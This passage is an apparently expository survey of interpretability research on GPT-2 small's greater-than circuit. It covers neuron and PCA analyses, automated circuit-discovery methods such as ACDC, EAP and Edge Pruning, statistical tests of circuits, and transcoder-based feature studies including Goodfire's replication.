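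- The tenth lowers all end years when the start year falls in roughly the last ten years of the century, when few valid answers remain. Lowering every year equally doesn't help the model choose between years, but it does move probability from years to other tokens.

The top ten neurons added together approximate greater-than, with the boundary in about the right place, though none of their individual patterns does so alone. The sums of the top 100 and the top 200 (only 6.5% of MLP 10) are much clearer, with a consistent jump in the logits between the start year and the year after it. The researchers judged these sums by their heatmaps and did not report a score for them.

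They also patched the top ten neurons as a group and got the same result as adding the ten separate effects. This supports treating the neurons' contributions as a sum despite layer normalisation. Each neuron outside the top ten has little effect alone, but including them sharpens the boundary. Hanna and colleagues found that contributions were similarly spread across neurons in the other MLPs.

### Ordered numbers that may not matter

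The toy assumes that a neuron can detect whether the start year is at least k. A neuron could do this easily if the vectors reaching the MLPs represented years in order, because it could then fire for every year past a certain point. Hanna and colleagues looked for such an order using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted the vectors from 97 sentences, one for each start year, in two dimensions.

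The inputs to the MLPs lie along a curve, with the start years increasing clockwise. The output of a7.h10, a head in the circuit, shows a similar order, but the output of a7.h8, a head outside it, shows none. The vectors that GPT-2 assigns to the two-digit tokens before the first layer are already ordered, although 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads would only have to join this cluster to the rest and carry the result to the final position.

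The researchers then tried to show that the model uses this order, but largely failed. Removing the dimensions that PCA had found barely changed performance. They also removed the start year from the heads' output with LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear probe could extract about a chosen property. The probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that patching the heads' value vectors with 01 inputs destroys the circuit's performance. The MLPs are non-linear, so they may be using traces of the start year that no linear probe detects. Another possible explanation is that LEACE only removes the start year, whereas the 01 inputs supply a wrong one. A model without the start year can still score fairly well by favouring late years, and the researchers don't report cutoff sharpness, which would have helped detect this.

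PCA may also have picked out the wrong directions. It finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, but the network may rely on one in which they vary only a little. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of two-digit comparisons in another language model, also found cases where the principal components had no causal role. The researchers then used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions by testing whether swapping values along them changes the model's answer, and found directions that did affect the comparison. Hanna and colleagues did not run such a search, so GPT-2 small may have a causal number direction that their methods missed.

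### The circuit on other prompts

Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuit works beyond "The war lasted from the year..." by trying three other prompts for which a number above YY is a sensible continuation. The model's probability difference was at least 69% on all three. They then ran the original circuit on these prompts with the rest of the model disabled, as in the first evaluation, and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered.

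| Prompt | Performance recovered by the year-span circuit |
|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

The prices are a better test than the reworded sentence because they involve no dates or durations. The circuit still recovers most of the performance on them, which suggests that it isn't specific to years. On the number sequence, GPT-2 also uses MLP 7 and two more heads, a6.h1 and a7.h11. Adding these three components to the circuit raised recovery to 90.3%. Lan and colleagues independently found a7.h11 in their circuits for numerals, number words and months, where it seems to carry information about the sequence to the last token. The extra components may therefore process the prompt's list structure, which the year-span sentence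 lacks.

GPT-2 also uses the circuit on prompts that call for a smaller number. Given "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it should favour years before YY, but it favours later ones. It makes the same mistake with "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", where the second number should be smaller because years BC count down. The original circuit recovers more than 90% of this behaviour too. Patching its components with inputs in which YY is 01 improves the answers, because the circuit then no longer pushes probability away from numbers below the real YY.

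The researchers found a similar tendency in random lists of four-digit numbers, where the next number could correctly be larger or smaller. After a short list, GPT-2 mostly predicts a number larger than the last one, but this preference fades as the list gets longer and is gone by 20 numbers. The greater-than circuit is again responsible. GPT-2 seems to predict a larger number more or less by default after seeing a number, which would explain why the circuit activates even in a sentence where the correct year is earlier.

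Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses a different set of heads and MLPs on three other kinds of prompt where the circuit would help. After "17YY is smaller than 17", any number above YY would make the statement true, but the model always predicts YY. It also has trouble when the answer must be exact. The right continuation of "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" is 05, but on sequences like this GPT-2 often adds 1 to the last number, even though the step is always larger than 1. On a falling sequence, "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", it spreads its probability about equally above and below YY.

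All of these prompts stop partway through a number, and the model has to supply the last two digits. Hanna and colleagues describe the tests as mainly qualitative and say that a full answer would require comparing the circuits much more closely.

### Lookup table or general comparison

The tests don't show whether GPT-2 small has learned something general about the order of numbers or has memorised which years come after which. Hanna and colleagues point out that the circuit could be a lookup table. The heads would pass "32" to the MLPs, which would raise the probability of the years memorised as later than "32". Such a table would be small, since there are only about a hundred two-digit endings.

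The success on prices doesn't rule out a lookup table. It shows that different contexts can activate the same mechanism, but that mechanism could be a table. A table could also produce the misfires if the wrong contexts activated it. The overlap with the circuits that Lan and colleagues found is also inconclusive. Months and numerals both depend on MLP 9, but one layer can store several separate lists, and removing the whole layer would damage them all.

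The ordered vectors are the best evidence for a general mechanism, but the researchers could not show that the model depends on them. The failures are more direct evidence against such a mechanism. GPT-2 small can pick later years but can't handle "smaller than", and a system that represented the order of numbers in a general way should be able to do both.

But Hanna and colleagues argue that simple memorisation is also a poor description. The model detects, imperfectly, when a sentence calls for a larger number, finds the number to compare with, and activates a mechanism that gives the right range of answers. It does this in sentences about prices and in lists of numbers, as well as in sentences about wars. They place GPT-2's ability somewhere between memorisation and generalisation.

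The toy example suggests why the question is hard to settle from the neurons. Its four neurons could be described as a table, because each stores a fact about a single end year, or equally as a procedure for comparison, because together they give the right answer for every start year. Researchers usually distinguish the two by testing a model on inputs that were absent from its training, but GPT-2 has almost certainly seen every two-digit number many times.

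## Automated searches for the circuit and independent tests of it

Hanna, Liu and Variengien found the greater-than circuit by hand, patching a few paths at a time and using heatmaps to decide which components to keep. In the same year, the circuit became a standard test case for programs that automate this search. Testing such programs requires behaviours whose circuits are already known, and few language-model behaviours had a fully described circuit. The year-span task was also convenient because a script can generate thousands of sentences, each paired with a version whose start year ends in 01, and the probability difference gives a graded score.

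### From a circuit diagram to an answer key

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced the search algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, where greater-than was one of five test cases. They treated GPT-2 small as a graph in which every head and MLP connects to every later one, and each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value vectors. This graph has about 32,000 connections, or edges. Grading a search algorithm requires knowing which edges belong to the circuit.

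The original study had no such list. It described groups of components and the links between groups, so Conmy and colleagues had to fill in the details. They linked MLPs in the same group, such as the four late ones, to one another, but linked heads only to heads in other groups. The hardest choice was which inputs to the heads' queries to include, because the original study had left all of these inputs intact. Those edges would have made up more than half of the list, so Conmy and colleagues included only the ones from early MLPs.

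The resulting answer key has 262 edges and scored a probability difference of 72% on a sample of year-span sentences, compared with 84% for the whole model. It is therefore a reasonable version of the hand-found circuit, but some of its edges come from a general rule or a compromise, and no experiment tested those edges individually.

### ACDC: deleting one edge at a time

ACDC compares the circuit with the whole model using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's, then

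KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

KL is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the circuit gives little probability to tokens that the model favours. The user supplies a set of sentences, their 01 partners and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the 01 sentences and save all its internal values.
2. Start with every edge in place and visit the components in order, from the output back to the input.
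3. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with the saved 01 value. Keep all earlier deletions in force.
4. Delete the edge for good if KL(without the edge) − KL(with the edge) < τ. Otherwise restore it, and go on to the next edge.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC tests each edge after removing many others, so its decisions can depend on the order in which it tests the edges.

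Conmy and colleagues show this with a toy network that computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

where a and b are both 1 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is 1 as long as either a or b is 1. ACDC tries a first, finds that corrupting it changes nothing, and deletes it. Corrupting b now changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps b. It has found only half of the mechanism, and it would have found the other half if it had started with b.

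On 100 year-span sentences, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the answer key, including a path from MLP 0 through the middle-layer heads to the late MLPs. Fewer than one in a hundred of GPT-2's edges are in the key, so this can't be luck. But ACDC found only 26% of the key's 262 edges, and people chose the sentences, the score and the threshold. The greater-than result therefore supports neither claim in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review that credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for tasks such as greater-than "without human intervention".

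The results depended heavily on the choice of score. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds and plotted the share of the key's edges it found against the share of all other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing. They compared ACDC with two older methods they had adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to switch off, and HISP ranks components using gradients.

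| Method | Area when the search used KL divergence | Area when the search used probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| HISP | 0.693 | 0.706 |

ACDC was the best of the three with KL divergence and by far the worst with probability difference. Conmy and colleagues explain that a search can over-optimise a task score. If deleting an edge makes the circuit better than the model at the task, ACDC deletes it, even though the edge is part of how the model behaves. The 68-edge circuit came from a run with probability difference, at a threshold of 0.01585, so the best-known greater-than result is one good outcome in a setting where ACDC did badly overall. The area of 0.461 exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers joined the points on the curve in the least favourable way.

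A method can have a large area and still make many errors on a graph of this size. Wrongly including just 1% of the edges outside the key would add more than 300 edges, more than the key contains.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which a loss L would change if an internal value changed slightly. For greater-than, L can be the probability difference with its sign reversed. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from component u to component v is

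score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ is the output of u on the normal sentence, z′ᵤ is its output on the 01 sentence, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L at the input of v. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In words, the score is the size of the change multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to it.

The input to v is a sum, so the same gradient applies to every edge that enters v. Scoring all 32,000 edges therefore takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. EAP averages the scores over many sentence pairs and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute values.

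In a later comparison on the name-completing task, using 200 examples and one GPU, ACDC took more than five hours and EAP took 21 seconds.

Syed and colleagues tested both methods against circuits found by hand for three tasks: greater-than, name completion, and Python documentation completion. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. They concluded that EAP was the better method overall.

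However, the estimates for individual edges were poor. On the Python task, which uses a model small enough to patch every edge directly, the EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. The approximation assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate from the normal value to the corrupted one, but for some edges the loss curve flattens out or bends.

The toy network is the worst case: when a and b are both 1, a slight change in either leaves y at 1, so both gradients are zero. EAP therefore scores both edges zero and finds neither. EAP can't use KL divergence as its loss for the same reason. The divergence between the intact model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

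### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this problem by measuring the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the normal sentence. They call the method EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. One can't write a sentence halfway between 1701 and 1732, but one can mix the vectors that represent the two sentences at the model's input. If z and z′ are those vectors for the normal and the 01 sentence, the score is

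score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × [sum over k = 1 to m of ∇ᵥL at the input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)]

With m = 1 step, the method is ordinary EAP. The researchers used m = 5, which takes five times as long as EAP but is still fast. On greater-than, m = 2 gave an unfaithful circuit, while every larger value they tried worked well.

In the toy network, five steps set both a and b to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn. The gradient for each is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4. Both edges now have a clear positive score, so a search would keep both.

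To build a circuit from the scores, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov started at the output and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that led into a component already in the circuit. They judged the result by its faithfulness instead of its overlap with the manual circuit. If s is the circuit's probability difference,

faithfulness = (s − score of the model on 01 sentences) / (score of the model on normal sentences − score of the model on 01 sentences)

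For greater-than, the model's probability difference is 81% on the normal sentences. It falls to −46% when every component receives the 01 sentence but the original start year still decides which answers count as right. These two values mark 100% and 0% faithfulness, so a circuit with 85% faithfulness, the level the researchers aimed for, has a probability difference of about 62%. The hand-found circuit recovered 89% of the model's performance when its score was simply divided by the model's, and it would recover about 93% on this scale.

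In small greater-than circuits, EAP-IG was about 10 percentage points more faithful than EAP. Ranking edges by their true effects, measured by patching each edge, did not clearly beat either method, even though EAP and EAP-IG only estimate those effects. An edge's effect in an intact model is not the same as its importance in a circuit from which a search has removed nearly everything else.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also searched separately for circuits on the price and number-list prompts from the original study. For any two of the three greater-than circuits, at least 60% of the components found in either one were in both, and the circuits shared about 40% of their edges. Each circuit also worked well on the other two kinds of prompt. The original researchers had only run their year-span circuit on the other prompts, so finding similar circuits in separate searches is better evidence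 that GPT-2 small reuses the same mechanism.

### Choosing the edges together

ACDC goes through edges one at a time, and EAP scores each edge as if the others were intact. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) chose all the edges together. Their method gives every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its normal value, at 0 the corrupted value, and in between a mixture of the two. Training adjusts the masks, but not GPT-2's weights, to keep KL divergence low while pushing most masks towards 0. The researchers then round each mask to 0 or 1.

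Bhaskar and colleagues drew greater-than sentences from five templates and corrupted each one with a random other start year instead of 01. They searched for circuits with 150 sentences, checked progress on another 150, and kept 12,240 for the final test. Earlier studies had usually searched for a circuit and scored it on the same examples, which favors edges that happen to suit those examples.

On these new sentences, Edge Pruning found considerably more faithful greater-than circuits than ACDC or EAP did, especially when the circuits had to be very small. EAP still performed respectably with 99.5% of edges removed, which leaves about 160, and it did better than ACDC at that size. The result shows that choosing edges one at a time makes circuits somewhat less faithful on this task, but not that the hand-found circuit is wrong, since Bhaskar and colleagues changed both the sentences and the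 corruption. They also warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the full model's computation.

### Why matching the manual circuit proves little

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC by comparing the edges it found with those people had already found. This comparison treated the manual circuit as correct, so a match can't also be evidence that the manual circuit is correct. If the manual circuit contains an unnecessary edge, a program that correctly leaves it out gets a lower score, and so does one that finds an edge the original researchers missed.

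Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the answer keys are not fully reliable, because they expect human researchers to have included extraneous edges and missed important ones. Syed and colleagues add that the method can't grade a search on tasks people don't yet understand, where automated searches would be most useful.

The manual and automated searches both used year-span sentences from the same generator and replaced the start year with 01, so both would miss a component that favours late years in every sentence. Still, the 68 edges show that a fixed rule picks out many of the same connections, which is evidence against the worry that the original researchers saw a pattern in their heatmaps that another search would not have found.

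High overlap with the hand-found circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the hand-found greater-than components was only 51% faithful. On their scale, this corresponds to a probability difference of about 19%, compared with 81% for the full model. The equivalent circuit for the name-completing task was 0% faithful.

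This can happen because overlap weights every component equally. On a grammar task, EAP's circuits failed until they were large enough to include one crucial edge, from the input vectors to MLP 0. Omitting that edge may leave other components in the circuit with corrupted information, but it hardly changes the number of shared components.

A program called Tracr turns a short piece of code into a transformer, so researchers know in advance which edges matter. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits in two Tracr transformers. ACDC did too, but only when it replaced values with zeros, and it did poorly with corrupted inputs. GPT-2's greater-than circuit wasn't built from known code, so the best available check is to test its behaviour in ways that the original researchers did not.

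### Looking for the worst inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made the test harder by searching for inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree most. For each of three tasks, they paired each of 1,000 normal sentences with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs. A sentence about a dispute in the 1600s could be paired with a corrupted one about a voyage in the 1100s, whereas the original test always kept the noun and century the same. The table shows the KL divergence between the model and the circuit.

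| Circuit | Mean, any replacement | Largest, any replacement | Mean, matching replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |

The greater-than circuit did best on every measure, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found no significant failures on edge cases. The worst pair was a prompt about a dispute that began in 1694 and a replacement prompt about a voyage that began in 1601. The model's three most likely endings were 95, 97 and 96, and the circuit's were 95, 99 and 97, all of which are valid. When the replacement voyage began in 1101, the circuit's third most likely ending was 50, which is invalid.

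Late start years may be the hardest because only five endings are valid after 94, while 98 are valid after 01, so the two sentences call for very different distributions. If the model spread its probability evenly over the valid endings, the divergence between the two distributions would be log(98/5), or about 3.0. The measured divergence is 5.31, so the number of valid endings explains which start years are hardest better than it explains how large the divergence is.

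When the replacements have the same noun and century, the circuit's output is on average almost the same as the model's. When the noun or century differs, the mean divergence is 2.09, so the circuit gives the model's preferred tokens roughly an eighth of the probability that the model gives them (using natural logarithms and averaging the ratios geometrically). Components outside the circuit must therefore carry information about the event or the century that affects GPT-2's probabilities. The circuit seems to be enough for choosing a later year, but it doesn't account for the model's whole distribution over later years.

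Sampling cannot rule out a worse pair, so Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many samples they would need to bound a high percentile of the divergence. If we cautiously count their million pairs as only 1,000 independent samples, we can be about 93% confident that the divergence is below 4.63 for at least 99% of greater-than pairs.

### Equivalence, independence and minimality

Shi and colleagues turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests.

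**Equivalence.** If a circuit reproduces the model, each should be equally likely to outperform the other on a randomly chosen sentence. This test is stricter than comparing averages, because a circuit would fail it if it matched the model's average score by doing slightly worse on 90% of sentences and much better on the rest. The original scores suggest that the result for greater-than could depend on the measure of performance, since the circuit had a lower probability difference than the model but a sharper cutoff at the start year.

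If the circuit performs the whole computation, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it. To test this **independence**, Shi and colleagues disable the circuit and check whether the damaged model's scores are still statistically related to the intact model's. If the damaged model still tends to do better on the sentences where the intact model does well, some of the relevant information must lie outside the circuit. The test can detect relationships of any shape, not just linear ones.

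They found that corrupting the greater-than circuit alone does more damage than corrupting the entire model, but the published probability differences show the opposite. The probability difference was −36.6% in the original study, when only the circuit received the 01 sentences, and −46% in the study by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, when the whole model did. Differences in the sentences or in the exact list of edges could explain the conflict. According to the published figures, the components outside the circuit contribute slightly when they receive the correct start year.

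**Minimality.** A minimal circuit has no unnecessary edges. To test an edge, Shi and colleagues add random edges from elsewhere in the model to the circuit, then compare the effect of removing the tested edge with the effect of removing one of the random ones. If the effects are similar, the edge is probably unnecessary. They also correct for the number of tests, because testing 262 necessary edges at the usual 5% level would otherwise wrongly flag about 13 of them.

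The greater-than circuit does badly on minimality, since about half of its edges can be removed without making it less faithful. This agrees with the ACDC run that kept only a quarter of the answer key. The original study may not be responsible for all of the surplus, because turning groups of components into a list of edges requires deciding which members to connect, and connecting all of them adds many edges that nobody tested.

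### How much a discovered circuit can vary

Research up to 2024 mostly asked which search method gave the best circuit. More recent work asks whether the same method would give the same circuit again. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. Each edge e has some true average importance S(e) over all the sentences that count as the task. Researchers can only compute an estimate Ŝ(e) from a sample, and they then apply a selection rule A with settings Λ, such as a threshold:

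circuit = A(all the estimates Ŝ(e), Λ)

The circuit therefore depends on the sentences, corruptions, rule and settings, as well as the model. According to the paper, researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are or how much the circuits would change with other choices.

The older greater-than results already show signs of this. Changing only the score that ACDC used lowered its area under the curve from 0.853 to 0.461. Keeping KL divergence as the score but replacing values with zeros instead of 01 values lowered it to 0.701. All three cases used the same model, GPT-2 small. These figures measure agreement with the answer key, so they don't directly show how many edges changed, but the area could not have fallen from 0.853 to 0.461 if the circuits had stayed the same.

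*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measures stability by comparing pairs of discovered circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 80 in common would score 80/120, or 67%. A method called CEAP matched or clearly beat EAP-IG on this index, but its circuits were not consistently more faithful. According to the paper, this is because both methods score edges while gradually moving the whole model from a corrupted input to a normal one. Corrupting all the edges outside the circuit takes the model off that path, and the resulting errors can outweigh any improvement in the scores.

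Stability and faithfulness therefore need separate tests. Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning gave circuits of very similar size and faithfulness from different random starting points, but such circuits can still contain different edges. In the toy network, the edge from a and the edge from b are each a perfectly faithful circuit, yet their Jaccard index is zero because they share no edges. A search that always returned the edge from a would be perfectly stable but would miss half of the mechanism.

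## Learned features in place of neurons

The automated searches treated each MLP in GPT-2 small as a single unit, so they could show that MLP 10 matters but not how it works. Hanna, Liu and Variengien looked inside it and found the greater-than computation spread over many neurons, few of which showed a clear pattern individually. Later researchers asked whether units other than neurons would give a simpler description.

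### Why neurons may be poor units

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated concepts. A neuron that promotes late years in a sentence about a war may also respond to something unrelated to numbers. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to find features. A feature is a direction in a network's internal vectors and typically combines many neurons.

Sparse autoencoders describe the vectors before and after an MLP, but they don't simplify the MLP itself. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. The strength of the connection therefore changes from one input to the next. Patching one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames switches on a later feature, but it wouldn't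 show whether English surnames do the same.

### How a transcoder works

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It takes the same input x, and researchers train it to give the same output using a larger set of features, most of which are inactive at any moment:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the residual stream. Training minimises

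loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in z)

The squared term penalises wrong outputs, while the sum pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse imitation. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, they used 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in one of its MLPs.

Transcoders make the connections between features easy to calculate. If feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j, then

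contribution of i to j = (activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it describes the connection for every input, and only the activation changes with the sentence. A similar formula covers connections that pass through an attention head, but it takes the head's attention weights as given.

### Greater-than in MLP 10

Dunefsky and colleagues applied transcoders to 100 sentences of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". They looked for the features in MLP 10's transcoder whose activations varied most across the start years. The top three features respond most strongly to certain ranges of start years. They raise the logits of years after those ranges and lower the logits of years before them.

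The researchers then traced what activates these features through a9.h1, one of the heads in the original circuit. The strongest connections came from MLP 0 features that respond to two-digit numbers, both on the test sentences and when the researchers used only the weights. Only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the result from the weights is unlikely to be a coincidence. The findings support the earlier conclusion that heads bring the start year to the MLPs, and they add a specific route through a9.h1. The original search had identified that head as an important input to MLP 9 and to the logits, but not to MLP 10.

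Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has a fixed output pattern, so it can't move the boundary between suppressed and promoted years on its own. For example, a feature might fire for start years from 30 to 39, promoting years from 40 onwards and suppressing those before 30. It would be useful for a war that began in 1734, but other features would have to separate 33, which is wrong, from 35, which is right. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that MLP 10 works roughly like this, with a small set of features that each cover a range of years.

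To compare features with neurons, the researchers kept only the k most variable features or neurons, set the rest to zero, and measured the probability difference for every k from 1 to 100. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while it took many more neurons to reach the same level. But the transcoder never matched the original model, and adding the 24th feature sharply lowered its score.

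That feature raises the logits of all years about equally, which Dunefsky and colleagues suggest might explain the damage. This can't be the whole explanation, because they calculated probabilities over the two-digit years alone. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so raising every year's logit equally would leave the score unchanged. The feature may instead cause the damage through MLP 11 or layer normalisation.

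The comparison may also be unfair to neurons. Most transcoder features are usually zero, but a neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero. A neuron whose activation varies a lot may have little effect on the years. The original study instead ranked neurons by the effect of patching them, and its top ten gave a rough version of greater-than.

Later work shows how much the ranking method can matter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". When they ranked units using integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of features. Ranking with another method, RelP, removed this difference, and about 200 neurons reproduced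 the model's behaviour almost perfectly. The result concerns another task and another kind of learned feature, but it weakens the general argument that neurons are too numerous to give a compact explanation.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

In GPT-2 small, several MLPs build up greater-than in steps. With a separate transcoder for each layer, similar features may have to appear in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

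imitated output of MLP i = sum over layers ℓ ≤ i of (W_dec from ℓ to i) × z_ℓ

Here z_ℓ holds the activations of the features in layer ℓ, and the formula leaves out constant terms. A feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has four decoder vectors, one each for MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11.

Researchers use these features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model reached its prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens, and its edges show how much one node contributes to another. The graph also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Adding these errors back keeps the MLP outputs identical to the original model's, so the graph explains the model's real prediction, though error nodes may make up part of the explanation.

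Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on GPT-2 small in a review on the website Neuronpedia. In the graphs made with cross-layer transcoders, somewhat more of the influence on the output generally came from the input tokens and somewhat less from error nodes, even when both designs had about the same number of parameters.

### Goodfire's replication

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested cross-layer transcoders on greater-than because MLPs do so much of the computation and researchers had already studied the circuit. The paper cites *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, published on 27 March 2025.

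Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text. It has 589,824 features (49,152 in each of the 12 layers), of which about 79 are active at a time. Its token accuracy is 59%, which presumably means that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same 59% of the time when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs.

The researchers then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely answers, they took the 16 features that contributed most, which gave 160 features before they removed duplicates. They ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different start years and used the logit lens to see which end years each feature promoted. Since a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, they added up its decoder vectors before applying the logit lens. They then picked by hand the features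 whose roles seemed especially clear or interesting. The table shows six of them.

| Feature | Start years for which it contributes | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all, with little variation | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 407684 | Nearly all, with little variation | Above about 15 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | The same low range |
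| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

Feature 425104 contributed more than any other to the answer 18. Its strongest activations are on larger years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But its heatmap has no boundary that moves with the start year, and it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790.

Feature 461858 is much more selective, contributing only for start years from 6 to 14. It promotes end years from 10 to 30 and suppresses those above about 30. Goodfire suggests that many similar features exist for other start years, and that a graph for 1711 wouldn't reveal them.

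Feature 402486 promotes small numbers, and Goodfire describes it as the inverse of greater-than. For a war that began in 1711, however, most of the numbers it promotes are valid. Like 461858, it may help keep the predicted war from lasting too long.

One of the six features, 399423, responds to parity. After an odd start year it promotes even end years and suppresses odd ones, although there is no reason for a war's start and end years to differ in parity. It ranked sixth among the 146 features contributing to the answer 20. Outside dates, it fires most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example on "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire proposes that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case. The evidence for this is example texts and a heatmap; no experiment switched the feature off. Of two related features, one promotes multiples of 5 and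 the other promotes numbers ending in 2, mostly after start years ending in 1.

Goodfire concludes that cross-layer transcoders find relevant, interpretable features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but give a less clear overall picture. The evidence about individual features is also inconsistent. Feature 349410 contributes only for the start year 11 in the test sentences, yet the other texts that activate it contain many different numbers below 30. Goodfire has no firm explanation, but suggests that the logit lens may miss interactions between features or may not transfer well to features that write to several layers.

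### Why the features look different from the MLPs

MLPs 9 and 10 favour years after the start year, but several of Goodfire's most influential features promote large years regardless of the start year. These findings are compatible because an MLP's output is a sum, so some features could promote large years in every sentence while others create the boundary at the start year. Goodfire doesn't report the sum of its features' heatmaps, which would show whether a boundary appears when the features are combined.

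The choice of prompt probably accounts for much of the difference. After 1711, 88 of the 100 possible endings are valid, so a feature that always promotes large years helps. After 1790, only nine are valid, and the same feature would often favour wrong answers.

How the studies selected components matters even more. Patching with 01 misses anything that favours late years in every sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked features by how much their activations vary, which also excludes constant features. Goodfire's ranking includes a feature's whole contribution to an answer, so constant features can rank highest. GPT-2 small may always have had a general bias towards late years that the earlier methods could not detect.

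Goodfire suggests that combining scores from many prompts might remove distracting features and leave a circuit closer to the original one. A simple average wouldn't remove feature 425104, because that feature contributes for nearly every start year. Ranking features by how much their contributions change with the start year would be a better test.

Picking features by hand makes it impossible to tell how common each type is, and could easily exaggerate the importance of unusual ones such as the parity feature. But it can't account for the prominence of feature 425104, which ranked highest for one of the answers before anyone chose which features to display.

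The features may also miss some of the dependence on the start year because the transcoder imitates GPT-2 imperfectly. Dunefsky and colleagues saw this kind of loss with their single-layer transcoders. One feature activated at 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the activations became 16.45 and 9.00, so much of the distinction disappeared. Goodfire didn't measure the probability difference using its features alone, so it's unclear how much of greater-than the features capture and how much remains in the error nodes.

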